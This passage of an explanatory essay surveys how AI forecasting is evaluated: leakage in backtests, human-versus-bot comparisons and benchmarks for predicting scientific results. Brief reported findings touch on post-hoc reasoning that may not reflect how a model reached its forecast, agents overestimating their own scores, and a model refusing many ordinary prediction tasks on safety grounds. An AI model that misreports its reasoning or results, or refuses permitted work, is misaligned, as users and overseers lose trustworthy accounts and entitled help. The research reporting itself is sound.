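Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Backtests can contain the same kind of clue. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 could use that question because her death had settled it. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no.

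At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this problem. Researchers can avoid it by using a question only if they could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

Questions written from later news articles cause more trouble, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask beforehand. The dataset's creators had added altered questions with the opposite answer, but weak classifiers still answered more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way, though they admit this is subjective.

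Tests built from news articles leave out other questions. If a company shuts down early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so such a test is unlikely to include a question about its revenue later that year, even though a forecaster in 2024 could easily have faced one.

Search engines leak information about later events because they often have the wrong date for a page, or because someone has updated the page since. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January–September. One result dated 14 January mentioned the prize. A search for "jan 6" restricted to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Even if all the pages are old, a modern search engine may rank them by what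 later turned out to matter. Doctors' summaries can similarly give away a diagnosis through the facts they include.

### How much leakage remains

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested an AI agent that searches the web before forecasting. Murphy used four defences:

- The search engine filtered results by date.
- A second model removed results that contained later information.
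- Tools for looking up data stopped at the forecast date.
- The agent could not open the web pages that settled the questions.

A further check by another model found later information in 1.5% of the remaining search results. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar rate of about 1.65% for a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater.

These estimates depend on how well researchers can detect leaks. When Alur and colleagues checked 502 search records by hand, they found 25 leaks. Their AI judge had identified 16 of them and had also flagged 65 clean records.

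The share of questions affected by leaks is also likely to be higher than the 1.5% of search results affected. If an agent read 20 results for each question, and each result had an independent 1.5% chance of leaking, about 26% of questions would have at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that figure, and some leaks reveal nothing useful.

### How well AI systems forecast now

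ForecastBench avoids these leaks by asking about events that have not happened yet. Its market questions come from prediction platforms, and its dataset questions come from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the case for parity is weaker for those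 systems.

The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation to newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully, comparing the benchmark to a race that the human runners left two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair.

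On market questions, Cassi's system also became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. But entrants can use the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 ForecastBench entrants had done worse on these questions than the price they received, and that none had reliably beaten it after a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A system could therefore score well by copying the price, without knowing why the event was likely.

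Alur and colleagues' results show that seeing the market price can help a forecasting system. On 76 market questions, their system's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.085 with search alone and 0.075 with search and the price. The price alone scored 0.096. But on a harder set of 1,610 questions from active prediction markets, the market did better than the system, scoring 0.111 to the system's 0.126.

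Metaculus provides a more direct comparison, because professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions each season. The table shows how far a team of ten professionals was ahead of a team of the ten best bots, in points per question. The intervals come from Metaculus, and the summer 2026 result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Professionals' lead | 95% confidence interval |
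|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | 11.41 to 28.63 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.37 to 4.87 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | p = 0.935 |

The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual forecasters are still human, though, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot that summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus competition in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

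### Accuracy without an explanation

A forecaster can do well just by knowing how often similar things happen. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to everyone else. If one of the favourites wins, this forecaster looks less well calibrated, because 20% of the favourites won instead of 10%.

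The better-informed forecaster has a slightly better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the one who treated all the cardinals alike. Both scores look excellent next to the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, even though the second forecaster knows nothing about any of the cardinals.

Murphy compared AI systems with a baseline that used no language model, only the market price for market questions and the frequency of similar past outcomes for dataset questions. Murphy converted Brier scores to a scale on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The baseline scored 69.9, an earlier version of Cassi's system 70.8, and Murphy's agent 73.3. Of the four AI systems tested, only Murphy's agent beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin overall. The overall scores of the other three are not evidence that they had good explanations for their forecasts,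 though they may have had them.

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tried to score explanations separately from answers in *WorldReasoner*. They gave agents a collection of dated articles and hid everything published after the forecast date. They measured whether agents chose the right answer and, in some conditions, whether their causal diagrams included the five events that mattered most.

| What the agent could use | Correct answers | Key events found |
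|---|---|---|
| Articles up to the forecast date | 68.8% | not measured |
| The same articles, plus a diagram of causes | 64.4% | 9.8% |
| Articles up to the day before the result, plus a diagram | 74.7% | 14.4% |
| The live web, plus a diagram | 88.8% | 10.5% |

All the questions had already been settled, so agents with live web access could look up what had happened. They got many more answers right than agents given only articles up to the day before, but they found fewer of the key events.

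The list of key events is also open to hindsight bias. After each result, an AI agent gathered evidence and wrote a causal explanation, which another agent turned into a diagram for scoring. If the result had gone the other way, these agents might well have picked different events, as Fischhoff's students did with facts about the war in Nepal. Human reviewers checked the events for accuracy, dates and relevance, and Chi and colleagues do not treat the diagrams as perfect. But a forecasting agent that correctly identified an important risk could still lose credit because the risk did not materialize. The matching rule was also strict, which helps explain the low percentages.

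### Whether the written reasons affect the forecast

A model may settle on a forecast and then write reasons to suit it. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this by making a forecasting model answer immediately, with its chain of thought left empty. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer it most often gave after reasoning. The questions asked for short free-form answers, so the two would rarely match by chance. Reasoning also barely changed the model's confidence and improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

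The written reasons may still be true, because the model had read news articles in its prompt and its immediate answer could have come from the same evidence it later cited. To test this, Sarfati and colleagues removed articles one at a time from a smaller model's prompt. In 460 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points on average. In 107 of those cases, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it did when the model answered the same prompt again.

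Some of these cases may have been false alarms, since each average came from only three answers and the shifts could be due to chance. The comparison also relied on overlapping words and characters, so it could miss a small but important edit. In another test, Sarfati and colleagues added a fake, misleading article to each of 489 prompts. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. So the model usually cited the misleading article when it relied on it, but its reasoning was a less reliable guide to which real articles mattered.

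Murphy gives an example of a reason that seems to have improved a forecast of whether WorldAtlas.com would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Five runs of the same agent gave an average probability of 57%. In one run, the agent concluded that the site used fixed map images, which take years to update, and lowered its forecast from 65% to 28%. The name did not appear in time. This is a single example chosen after the result was known, but the reason does favour one outcome over the other.

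In preliminary tests, Murphy gave a model the reasoning from several runs without their probabilities and asked it for a final forecast, which was worse than a simple average of the probabilities. Alur and colleagues also found that averaging beat a model that read the individual forecasts and made its own, because the model gave too much weight to unusual opinions. They got better results by having the model look for disagreements and run new searches to resolve them. In their system, the written reasons were more useful for deciding what to check than for choosing a probability directly.

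Murphy also tested using the likelihood ratio to update forecasts. For each batch of search results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating and divided the first by the second. Ratings of 8 and 3 give 8.5 / 3.5, or about 2.4, which would raise a forecast from 50% to 71%. Because searches often repeat the same evidence, Murphy reduced the effect of each ratio. With the adjustment that worked best, the forecast would rise only to about 58%.

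The best version of this likelihood method scored 65.7 on 80 questions, up from 63.1 for the starting probabilities. The agent scored 70.4 when it revised its forecast in the usual way using the same evidence. Murphy chose the adjustment using the same questions, which should have raised the likelihood method's score. The updating is mathematically sound, but it depends on good estimates of how well the evidence fits each outcome, and the model's ratings were apparently too crude.

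### Scoring the reasons themselves

Other researchers look for signs of good forecasting in the written reasons. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 55,463 forecasts with written reasons from a human forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o scored the reasons for each forecast on 60 features, such as using statistics or oversimplifying, and the researchers combined the scores into a single measure of quality.

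The correlation between this measure and accuracy was 0.19 for individual forecasts, so the measure accounted for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. For forecasters over a whole season, the correlation was 0.51, partly because luck averages out over many questions. The measure was better at identifying weak forecasters than at identifying the best.

GPT-4o's training data could have included the results of these old questions. But the measure worked almost as well on forecasts collected after the model's cutoff, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.46.

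In a direct comparison on individual forecasts, human ratings of the reasons in the original tournament correlated less strongly with accuracy than the AI-based measure did (0.07 versus 0.23). The raters tended to rate longer explanations higher, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

Karvetski and colleagues' measure helps identify people who reason carefully. It does not test whether they named the right cause, and a careful forecaster can be right about the outcome but wrong about its cause. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) includes a similar caution about 1,456 explanations that models wrote for football forecasts. A model labelled each explanation by whether it mentioned factors such as injuries, recent form or betting odds. These labels show what an explanation mentions, but not whether it is correct or influenced the forecast.

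### Forecasts with an "if"

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. It comes closer to testing an explanation because the forecaster must state in advance how much the supposed cause matters.

Suppose a novice and an analyst both give a 50% chance that a company's shares will fall after its next report. The novice is guessing. The analyst believes that missed profit forecasts push shares down, and gives an 80% chance of a fall if the company misses and 30% if it does not. If the chance of a miss is 40%, the analyst's overall probability is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5.

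The analyst's and the novice's unconditional forecasts will get the same Brier score whatever happens. Their conditional forecasts differ, because the novice would give a 50% chance that the shares fall whether or not the company misses expectations, while the analyst would give 80% if it misses. If the company misses and its shares fall, the analyst's conditional forecast will score much better than the novice's.

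Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the conditions occurs. If the company meets its forecast, nobody can score the 80% probability for the case where it misses. When a condition has a 5% chance of happening, 1,000 questions will yield only about 50 scores for it.

A conditional forecast may also be right for the wrong reason. A recession could cause a company to miss its profit forecast and independently push its shares down. Shares would then tend to fall after a miss even if investors ignored the miss. To measure the effect of the miss, a researcher would need to see the same company on the same day with and without the miss.

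Sometimes a forecast affects which condition occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses this problem and cites the UN climate panel's predictions of global temperature under different levels of air pollution. If an alarming prediction for high pollution persuaded governments to cut emissions, nobody would find out whether that prediction was accurate.

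### Running the same world many times

Simulations can be rerun many times from the same point, unlike real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) paused eight computer strategy games at turn 60 and ran each one forward 1,000 times with different random events. If a city fell in 300 of the 1,000 runs, its true probability of falling was about 30%. A forecast of 50% would have a squared error of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. Comparing a forecast with this probability is a better test than comparing it with a single outcome, which can make a poor forecast look good by luck.

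The 24 models read a report on the game and made a forecast. They then learned one fact about later events in the game and forecast again. In 185 of the 400 cases, the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points. Models moved their forecasts in the right direction in 86% to 94% of these 185 cases, but often by the wrong amount. Across all 400, learning the fact did not improve accuracy on average. The average error afterwards was 0.119, compared with 0.064 for a baseline calculated without the fact, from frequencies in other games.

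A model can make a forecast worse by moving it in the right direction but too far. Suppose a fact should raise a probability from 50% to 60%, but a model raises it to 90%. The squared error is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, compared with 0.01 if the model had left the forecast at 50%. A model can therefore identify a relevant cause and still forecast badly because it gives that cause the wrong weight.

Lee and colleagues also simulated outbreaks of a disease with and without a vaccination campaign. Because they ran the same outbreak both ways, any difference beyond chance came from the vaccine. All 23 models with complete answers predicted infections under vaccination better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. This is some evidence that models can use a causal explanation to make a forecast, at least when a report describes the disease and the vaccine's effect is well understood. But when nobody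 received a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations. The study simulated only four outbreaks, and most models used their lowest available reasoning settings, so they might do better with more time to reason.

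## Whether models that can explain scientific results can also predict them

Scientific findings are a good way to test whether a language model can predict results as well as explain them. A model given a new finding can usually explain it using the chemistry or biology it learned in training. It is harder to tell whether the model would have predicted the finding from the same knowledge before anyone ran the experiment.

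### Four questions about each advance

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Most came from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and widely read AI papers. The collection is called CUSP, and it has up to four kinds of question for each advance:

- Will the advance happen by a given date?
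- Which of four technical approaches will achieve it?
- How would you solve the problem? (The model proposes its own method.)
- In which month will the result become public?

Six models answered the questions. On advances published after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it scored only 49.1% on whether the advance would happen, compared with 50% for guessing, and none of the other models scored above 52.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that current models reason well about existing science but are much weaker at anticipating what comes next.

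If that were the whole explanation, scores should drop sharply at each model's cutoff, because earlier advances could be in its training data. Four of the models had cutoffs late enough for a comparison:

| | Whether it happens: before cutoff | After cutoff | Which approach: before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3% | 49.1% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5% | 52.6% | 76.2% | 69.9% |
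| DeepSeek R1 | 48.8% | 48.0% | 61.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.6% | 52.6% | 49.7% | 46.6% |

The models did slightly worse at choosing approaches after the cutoff, but they scored close to 50% on whether an advance had happened, even for advances before the cutoff. They may not have memorized individual papers, but the kind of question made far more difference than the date, so the contrast between 79.2% and 49.1% is weak evidence of a gap between hindsight and foresight.

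The question about approaches also presupposes success, because one of its four options is the approach that worked. The model is given a problem and chooses the approach most likely to solve it by a certain date. It can do well by recognizing a good explanation for a success, even if it could not have predicted whether any approach would succeed.

### What the yes-or-no questions measure

Wu and colleagues had a language model alter claims from real papers to create questions with the answer "no". One original question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by that date, but it did appear. The altered question asked whether researchers would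 show that the drug does not strengthen the pain relief, and GPT-5.4 wrongly answered yes.

A careful forecaster might well have answered no to both, since any one very specific finding is unlikely to appear by a particular month. That would have scored 50%, so a score near 50% is compatible with good judgement. This explanation doesn't apply to GPT-5.4, which answered yes more often than no.

Some of the "no" answers are also doubtful, because an altered claim only had to go beyond what the paper's abstract supported. One abstract reported that interactions between metal atoms matter more than the supporting oxide in certain catalysts. The altered question added "for particle sizes below 2 nm", a detail the abstract did not mention. GPT-5.4 found the paper through a web search and answered yes, which counted as an error even though nothing in the abstract shows that the altered claim is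 false.

GPT-5.4 did about as well as a model that always answers no would. Its score of 49.1% is the average of its accuracies on the original and altered claims. Always answering no would average 50%, because it would get every original claim wrong and every altered claim right. Wu and colleagues instead compare the 49.1% with 57.03%, which is the share of all the yes-or-no questions whose answer is no (3,656 of 6,411). GPT-5.4 appears eight points worse in that comparison because the two figures are calculated differently.

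An experiment with web search shows how little the yes-or-no questions depend on foresight for this model. These are GPT-5.4's results on 123 advances from after its cutoff:

| | No search | Search limited to older material | Unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it happens | 53% | 49% | 55% |
| Which approach | 82% | 77% | 92% |
| When (from 0 to 1) | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

When GPT-5.4 had unrestricted search and could look up the published result, it did much better on questions about dates, somewhat better on approaches, and hardly any better on whether the advance had happened. If a model cannot answer a question even with the result available, that question is a poor test of whether the model could have predicted the result.

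However, the format is only part of the explanation. Unrestricted search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 57% to 67% on advances after its own cutoff, so some models could use the answer. People given the same background material as GPT-4o also outperformed it on yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, answering 73.0% correctly compared with 52.5%. Many of the results were already public when people took part, and although they were told to skip any they recognized, some may have been helped by partial memories. GPT-4o was also an old model by then.

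The other two kinds of question are better evidence of weak foresight, though they have problems too. GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how well they matched the method researchers used, but a different method might have worked as well. All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o. But the collection includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who correctly expected some advances of this kind to take years would look too pessimistic.

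### Choosing between two candidates

Models have done better in tests that put two possibilities side by side. On BrainBench, a test about neuroscience findings published by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues in 2025, language models surpassed human experts. According to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites the results in a published paper's abstract, leaving the background and methods unchanged, and the test-taker must pick the original.

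CUSP's yes-or-no questions also use altered findings, but a model is given one claim at a time and can answer yes to both versions. In BrainBench it has to choose between two versions, so a general tendency to answer yes or no can't affect the score. BrainBench also gives the model a full description of the experiment. However, the actual result is one of the options, and the model may pick it because the other version reads less naturally or fits the background less well. Wen and colleagues consider the task easy, since even a small model from 2023 scored over 80% after extra training.

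Their own test leaves out the results. The model reads descriptions of two ideas from AI research, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and picks the one it expects performed better on a set of benchmarks. They used 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was published after the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A model's choice can depend on which idea comes first, so they asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong.

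| Version of GPT-4.1 | Correct |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 51.4% |
| Trained on which of two earlier ideas had won | 77.0% |
| Trained on its own reasoning as well as the winner | 48.0% |

The extra training used 6,000 older pairs of ideas. Training the model only on which idea had won made it a much better predictor, but training it on reasons as well as results did not help. Wen and colleagues had kept only reasoning that led to the right answer. They suspect that much of it was still unsound, since a model that is right about half the time by luck will often be right for bad reasons.

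A model can learn to predict results well without being able to explain them. Wen and colleagues call their system a black box and cannot rule out that it relies on superficial features of the descriptions. They checked 289 such features, including how mathematical or specialized an idea sounded. The system's accuracy averaged 68.5% on pairs of ideas where a feature pointed to the wrong one, so most of its success did not depend on any one of these features.

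The system also beat human experts, but in a small comparison. On 45 pairs about language models, it got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five researchers got 22 right (48.9%). On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, it got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

### Predicting laboratory measurements

The results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology have been harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested 15 models, without web access, on 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025. The models had to choose an option, describe the result or give a number within an acceptable range. They answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, compared with about 20% for experts in the relevant fields.

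The experts were much better than the models at knowing which results they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment, and they were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. Since they averaged only 20% overall, they can have given the top rating to no more than a quarter of the questions. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% regardless of how feasible they rated a question. A scientist could therefore use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to decide which predictions to act on.

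Sehwag and colleagues also found that giving models background facts, chosen by experts from earlier research, raised their accuracy by about three percentage points on average. The models already got most of these facts right when asked directly. Yet when they wrote their own background notes before answering, their accuracy usually fell. They had much of the necessary knowledge but were poor at identifying which parts mattered. Similarly, the model in Ling's experiments could identify the decisive medical fact only after seeing the whole case.

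That study included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models as agents that could search the web, write programs and run simulations for up to eight hours. Each task described a set of experiments, such as the same chemical reaction with 13 different additives, and the agent had to rank them by a measured result, such as how much product each yielded. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

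On 100 tasks from published papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 0.478, adjusted for the many tasks it refused on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431 at medium effort. In a typical run, the agent put 64% of experiment pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The tasks were partly chosen for their difficulty, so these scores may understate how well agents would do on ordinary experiments.

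Agents could in principle find the published results online, but the rules forbade using them, and an agent that came across one had to stop and record it. Tu and colleagues also included 16 tasks based on unpublished experiments, so the agents could neither remember nor look up the results. Twelve of the 13 model setups still did significantly better than random. This is good evidence that current models have some real ability to predict experiments.

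Models' ability to predict results varies greatly, even within one set of materials. Two of the unpublished tasks involved ranking battery electrolytes made by dissolving the same salt in different solvents. Every setup scored between 0.89 and 0.95 at ranking them by how well they conduct electricity, but none scored above 0.07 at ranking them by the range of voltages they can withstand, and one scored −0.55.

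The result often depended on whether the agent had chosen the right mechanism. One task was to rank eight glowing compounds by how efficiently they turn absorbed light into emitted light. Every agent spent between 4.7 and 8 hours on quantum-chemistry calculations. In five runs, agents based their rankings on the ways a compound can lose energy without emitting light, and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. In four others, they based them mainly on how strongly the compound emits, and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. A chemist could reasonably cite either factor to explain why one compound glows more than another, but only energy loss predicted the ranking of these eight well.

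More calculation did not make up for a poor choice. GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.8 times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort and scored no better. The agents' estimates of their own scores also gave little warning of failure. In 63 reports that included an estimated score for the agent's own ranking, the estimates were 0.20 too high on average and were almost unrelated to the actual scores.

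The agents' rankings also correlated much more strongly with one another (0.52 on average) than with the measurements (0.33). One reason is that the agents often assumed a result would rise or fall steadily with a condition such as temperature. About a quarter of their rankings followed such a trend almost perfectly, compared with 11% of the real ones. Tu and colleagues had avoided experiments with a perfectly steady trend, so this assumption looks worse here than it would in everyday research. Even so, agreement among several models is weaker evidence for a prediction than it seems if they all rely on the same assumption.

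A model can be good at research without making accurate forecasts of this kind. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models choose a series of AI experiments and interpret the results, while another model did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts in less than half the computing time. But it saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so it could recover quickly from a wrong guess.

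### Measuring what an explanation adds

None of these tests compares forecasts made with and without an explanation. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures an explanation's contribution by changing only the explanation and keeping the experiment and forecaster the same. Predictive credit is the gain in forecast accuracy from adding a particular explanation to a bare description of the case.

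The experiments were changes to machine-learning programs, such as giving a program more detailed information about molecules. A language model explained why a change should help or hurt. Separate calls to the model then forecast how much the program's performance would change, under three conditions:

- The forecaster saw a bare description of the program and the planned change.
- The forecaster saw the description and the explanation written for that case.
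- The forecaster saw the description and an explanation borrowed from another case.

The borrowed explanation is there because almost any explanation might help a little, for example by reminding the forecaster that such changes usually have small effects. An explanation that captures something about its own case should do better than a borrowed one. Ning and colleagues therefore calculate two differences:

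Gain over the description = error with the bare description − error with the case's own explanation

Gain over a borrowed explanation = error with the borrowed explanation − error with the case's own explanation

Suppose forecasts are off by an average of 3 points with the bare description, 2 points with the case's own explanation, and 2.2 points with an explanation borrowed from another case. The case's own explanation reduces the error by 1 point compared with the description, but by only 0.2 points compared with the borrowed explanation, so most of the benefit would have come from any similar explanation. An explanation counts as informative about its own case only if both differences are positive.

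Ning and colleagues collected forecasts for 336 cases before anyone looked at the outcomes. Of the cases, 120 were small artificial learning problems, 72 used Tox21, a public dataset on the biological activity of chemicals, and 144 used other public datasets from the website OpenML. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the explanations and made the forecasts.

In one Tox21 example, the model predicted how the same change would affect two versions of a program that differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a run. It predicted that the first version's performance would fall by 0.010 because the program would become less able to distinguish different molecules, and that the second's would rise by 0.012 because the program would have more information about each molecule's ring structure. Performance fell in both cases, by 0.020 and 0.010. Either explanation would have sounded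 reasonable afterwards if performance had moved in the predicted direction.

For the first of those two cases, the forecaster predicted a fall of 0.003 from the bare description, a fall of 0.013 with the case's own explanation, and a rise of 0.001 with the other explanation. The case's own explanation clearly helped, but the example was not typical, even though Ning and colleagues chose it without looking at its outcome.

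### Agreement without accuracy

The forecaster made two independent forecasts for each case under each condition. Ning and colleagues call the distance between the two forecasts drift. These are the averages for the 72 Tox21 cases, on a scale where 0.5 is the performance of a program that guesses and 1 is perfect:

| What the forecaster saw | Distance between the two forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
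| Bare description | 0.01004 | 0.02056 |
| Description and the case's own explanation | 0.00357 | 0.02041 |
| Description and a borrowed explanation | 0.00411 | 0.02023 |

The case's own explanation reduced the distance between forecasts by 64.5%, and a borrowed explanation reduced it by 59.1%, but the forecasts' errors hardly changed. The error was 0.02056 with the description, 0.02041 with the case's own explanation, and 0.02023 with a borrowed one. The differences between the case's own explanation and the other two, 0.00015 and 0.00018, are far too small to distinguish from zero.

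Two forecasts can agree more without being any more accurate. Suppose a change will improve performance by 2 points, and a forecaster predicts −1 the first time and 3 the second. The forecasts are 4 points apart, and their errors are 3 and 1, an average of 2. Now suppose an explanation persuades the forecaster that the change will have no effect, and it predicts 0 both times. The forecasts agree perfectly, but the average error is still 2.

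People often ask a model the same question several times and trust an answer more if the model repeats it. If each attempt starts from the same written explanation, the answers may agree only because of that explanation.

In a follow-up test that may help explain this, Ning and colleagues gave a related model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, different parts of the Tox21 explanations. The average distance between forecasts was 0.0043 with the bare description, 0.0038 with only the text about mechanisms and 0.0025 with only the predicted numbers. So the forecasts may have been closer together mainly because they started from the same number. This comparison was exploratory, and the size of the effect was unstable. Full explanations had reduced the distance by about 60% in an earlier run with the same model and prompts, but by only about 25% in this one. In both runs, the average error was slightly higher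 with explanations than without them.

The OpenML cases did not show a confirmed increase in agreement. They are also harder to interpret, because a program meant to extract the main claims from each explanation returned nothing for 78 of the 144. Ning and colleagues later gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the full text of all 144 explanations. The average error was 0.0826 with the description alone, 0.0831 with the case's own explanation and 0.0820 with a borrowed one.

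In the 120 artificial problems, the model proposed the changes itself. It stated a direction for 111 of them and predicted an improvement in 109. It was right 65 times, and predicting an improvement every time would have been right 64 times. Its reasons varied from change to change, but almost all of them led to the same forecast.

### A mechanism that did help

To check whether these results arose because the forecaster ignored explanations, Ning and colleagues wrote some explanations themselves for 40 further cases. The data followed a straight-line rule in half of the cases and a curved one in the other half. The planned change, which allowed a program to fit curves, raised accuracy by an average of 11.4 percentage points where the rule was curved and lowered it by 1.1 points where the rule was straight.

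The description did not reveal which kind of rule a case had. A true note stated the kind correctly, and a false note stated the opposite. Neither note mentioned the result.

| What DeepSeek V4 Flash saw | Average error (percentage points) | Distance between the two forecasts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare description | 6.39 | 0.77 |
| Description and true note | 3.80 | 1.28 |
| Description and false note | 8.15 | 0.67 |

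The true note reduced the error by 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 2.9). The forecaster could therefore use a correct mechanism to improve its forecasts, but an incorrect one misled it. The forecasts were furthest apart with the true note and closest together with the false one, so in this experiment, judging the notes by how closely the forecasts agreed would have favored the false note.

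The true note had an advantage over the model's own explanations because it contained a fact missing from the description. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote its explanations from much the same information the forecaster had, so they could help only by drawing conclusions the forecaster would have missed. A forecaster from the same model family may well reach those conclusions unaided. This control experiment therefore shows that a forecaster can use a good explanation, but not whether a model can write one.

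### How far the null result reaches

Ning and colleagues describe predictive credit as unconfirmed, which does not mean it is zero. In the Tox21 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the gain over the description runs from about −0.0028 to 0.0030. Since the average error was about 0.02, the explanations could have reduced it by as much as 15% or increased it by about 13%.

All the explanations and forecasts came from the DeepSeek V4 family. A stronger model might write better explanations, and a weaker forecaster might benefit more from them. The experiments all tested changes to machine-learning programs, and the effects were often small and depended partly on chance. Explanations might be more useful in a field where mechanisms have large and predictable effects.

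The borrowed explanations were often too similar to the correct ones for a strong test. In the Tox21 and OpenML cases, they came from the same task and the same planned change, with only a different random seed. The two outcomes went in the same direction in 27 of 36 Tox21 pairs and 54 of 72 OpenML pairs. A borrowed explanation could therefore be right about both cases, which left a correct explanation little chance to beat it.

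The artificial problems provided a sharper contrast because their borrowed explanations came from a different kind of change. On one of two performance measures, the average error was 0.191 with the case's own explanation and 0.241 with a borrowed one, and the confidence interval for the difference just excluded zero. The other measure showed no clear difference. This is weak evidence that an explanation can contain information specific to its case, and it suggests that the seed-swapped comparisons could have missed such an effect.

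Accuracy showed no confirmed gain over the bare description in any of the three sets of cases, and the similarity of the borrowed explanations does not affect this comparison.

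## Whether models recognise which explanations would have predicted the outcome

Measuring predictive credit takes many forecasts, with and without each explanation. It would be quicker if a model could compare explanations directly. In this recognition task, a judge learns the outcome and reads two explanations of it, one recorded before the event and one written afterwards. The judge then says which explanation would have made the outcome seem more likely to someone who knew only what people knew beforehand.

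Whether an explanation would have predicted the outcome doesn't depend on when it was given. An accident report, though written afterwards, can identify a real warning sign, and a remark made the night before can fit any outcome.

Forecasting well is a different ability from recognising which explanations would have predicted the outcome. Wen and colleagues' trained model could pick the better of two research ideas without explaining its choices. Ling's model could recognise a decisive medical fact that it had failed to ask for.

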